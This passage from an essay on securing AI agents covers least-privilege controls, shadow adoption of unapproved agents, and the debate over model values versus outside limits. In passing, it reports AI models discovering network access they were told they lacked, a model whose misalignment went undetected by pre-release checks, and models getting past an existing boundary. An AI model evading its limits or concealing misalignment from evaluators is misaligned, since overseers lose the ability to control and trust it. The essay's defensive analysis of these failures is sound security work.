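Cost still matters, as the critic of Anthropic's paper argued. If each attempt costs 10p and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker should expect to spend about £100. That would deter someone trying to steal a £20 voucher but not someone trying to steal the payroll.

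Some access limits make an attack impossible in practice but not in theory. An attacker could guess a random 128-bit key, but at a trillion guesses a second, that would take billions of billions of years on average.

A company can't tell from a control's name whether it only creates friction. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* lists credential rotation and network segmentation among the controls that only create friction, while Sprinto includes expiring tokens and missing network routes among those that pass the test. Both can be right, because a password that changes every 90 days may give a thief weeks of access, while a token that expires with the task may give a few minutes. Similarly, a segmented network that allows one connection between segments still has a path across it.

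The best reply to the objection about flaws is that flaws make least privilege more necessary. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends putting systems that are hard to patch or verify inside more restrictive layers, and giving each part of a connected system only the access it needs. A flaw in one part then exposes less. For example, if an agent's harness has no payment credential, a faulty policy engine can't let the agent pay anyone through that harness.

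Extra layers help less if they share software, because one flaw in a shared component can defeat them all. Similarly, two reviewers who are alike can both miss the same bad action.

A company also has to confirm that an access path it believes it has removed is really gone. Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Regular tests from inside the agent's environment could have revealed the connection before the models found it.

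### When limits drive staff to other tools

Tight limits can prevent agents from doing a lot of useful work. In one case, one-way labels cut an agent's completion of Slack tasks from 93% to 20%. Christodorescu and colleagues say every policy for agents has to settle this trade-off, because agents perform better with more access and least privilege restricts that access.

Employees whose approved agent keeps failing may use an unapproved one. Clinton calls this shadow adoption and warns that a company usually has no records of these tools and no way to turn them off. An unapproved agent bypasses the template, the harness and the log, so a strict policy could reduce the harm from approved agents but increase total harm.

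For example, suppose approved agents cause an average loss of £1 per task under moderate limits and 20p under strict ones, while unapproved agents cause £5. If staff use unapproved agents for 2% of tasks under moderate limits and 20% under strict ones, the average losses are

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 5 = 1.08 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.20 \times 5 = 1.16.$$

The strict policy is slightly worse overall, although it makes each approved agent five times safer. These numbers are invented, and neither Clinton nor OpenAI reports how often strict limits have this effect. Clinton's employer and OpenAI also sell agents, so they benefit when companies approve more of them. But the mechanism is plausible, and security teams have long had the same trouble with file-sharing sites.

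Organizations can give people less reason to bypass access limits by making the approved route quicker and keeping the tightest limits for actions that could do serious harm. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. When a task needs more access, the agent should pause and request it, so that nobody has to work around the system. At Anthropic, compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform. Clinton doesn't count this as shadow adoption because the security team can see the agents.

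A company can also protect its data directly by having its databases refuse queries from agents that aren't on the register. An employee could still paste a document into a public chatbot, so the approved tool has to be good enough that people want to use it.

The risk of shadow adoption is a reason to loosen a limit only if the limit does more harm than it prevents. Companies keep approval for large payments even when staff find it slow, and they should do the same for agents.

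### Values, outside limits or both?

These objections are part of a wider disagreement about what should make a model safe. One view is that safety must rest mainly on the model's values and judgement, because nobody can write rules for every situation and limits can't catch bad advice. Agents also need wider access as they take on harder work, so the limits protect less as the stakes rise.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and priorities the company wants its models to have, makes part of this case. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to situations that a rule's author didn't foresee.

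The opposite view is that safety must not depend on a model's values, because nobody can verify them well enough. According to OpenAI's guide, authorization controls must keep working when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned". Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the input and context. Clinton writes that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection but that attacks still sometimes succeed.

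The incidents of 2026 showed that Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed how misaligned Mythos 5 was, which is a reason not to rely on judgements about a model's values. But outside limits can fail too, as they did that year when several OpenAI models got past an existing boundary.

Many people therefore want both access limits and a model that behaves well. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that making the model itself more robust is valuable but rarely enough, and they want fixed controls at several layers around it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies a similar argument to the model's own priorities. It asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight during the current period, in case training has failed to give it good values, and it treats good values as a protection in case training has failed to make Claude respect oversight. Anthropic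 accepts that this priority might sometimes stop Claude from doing something good.

Combining a model's good values with access limits protects less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task in 10,000, and the limits fail in one test in 100. Multiplying the two gives one harmful result in a million tasks. But the tests may have used a model that wasn't really trying to get past the limits. If a capable model that was trying would succeed half the time, there would be one harmful result in 20,000 tasks.

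The companies also differ on what evidence should lead to more autonomy. The constitution says Anthropic expects to let AIs take more kinds of action on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows, although it treats giving them irrevocable power as a much larger step. OpenAI advises companies to consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that the limits on it work.

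OpenAI's test is better for actions that software can recognise and stop, such as payments. A company can check whether a gateway refuses a payment of £10,000 far more easily than it can check whether a model is honest. When the agent compared printing contracts, there was no action to refuse, so the company had to depend on the agent's judgement and on whoever read the contract before signing it.
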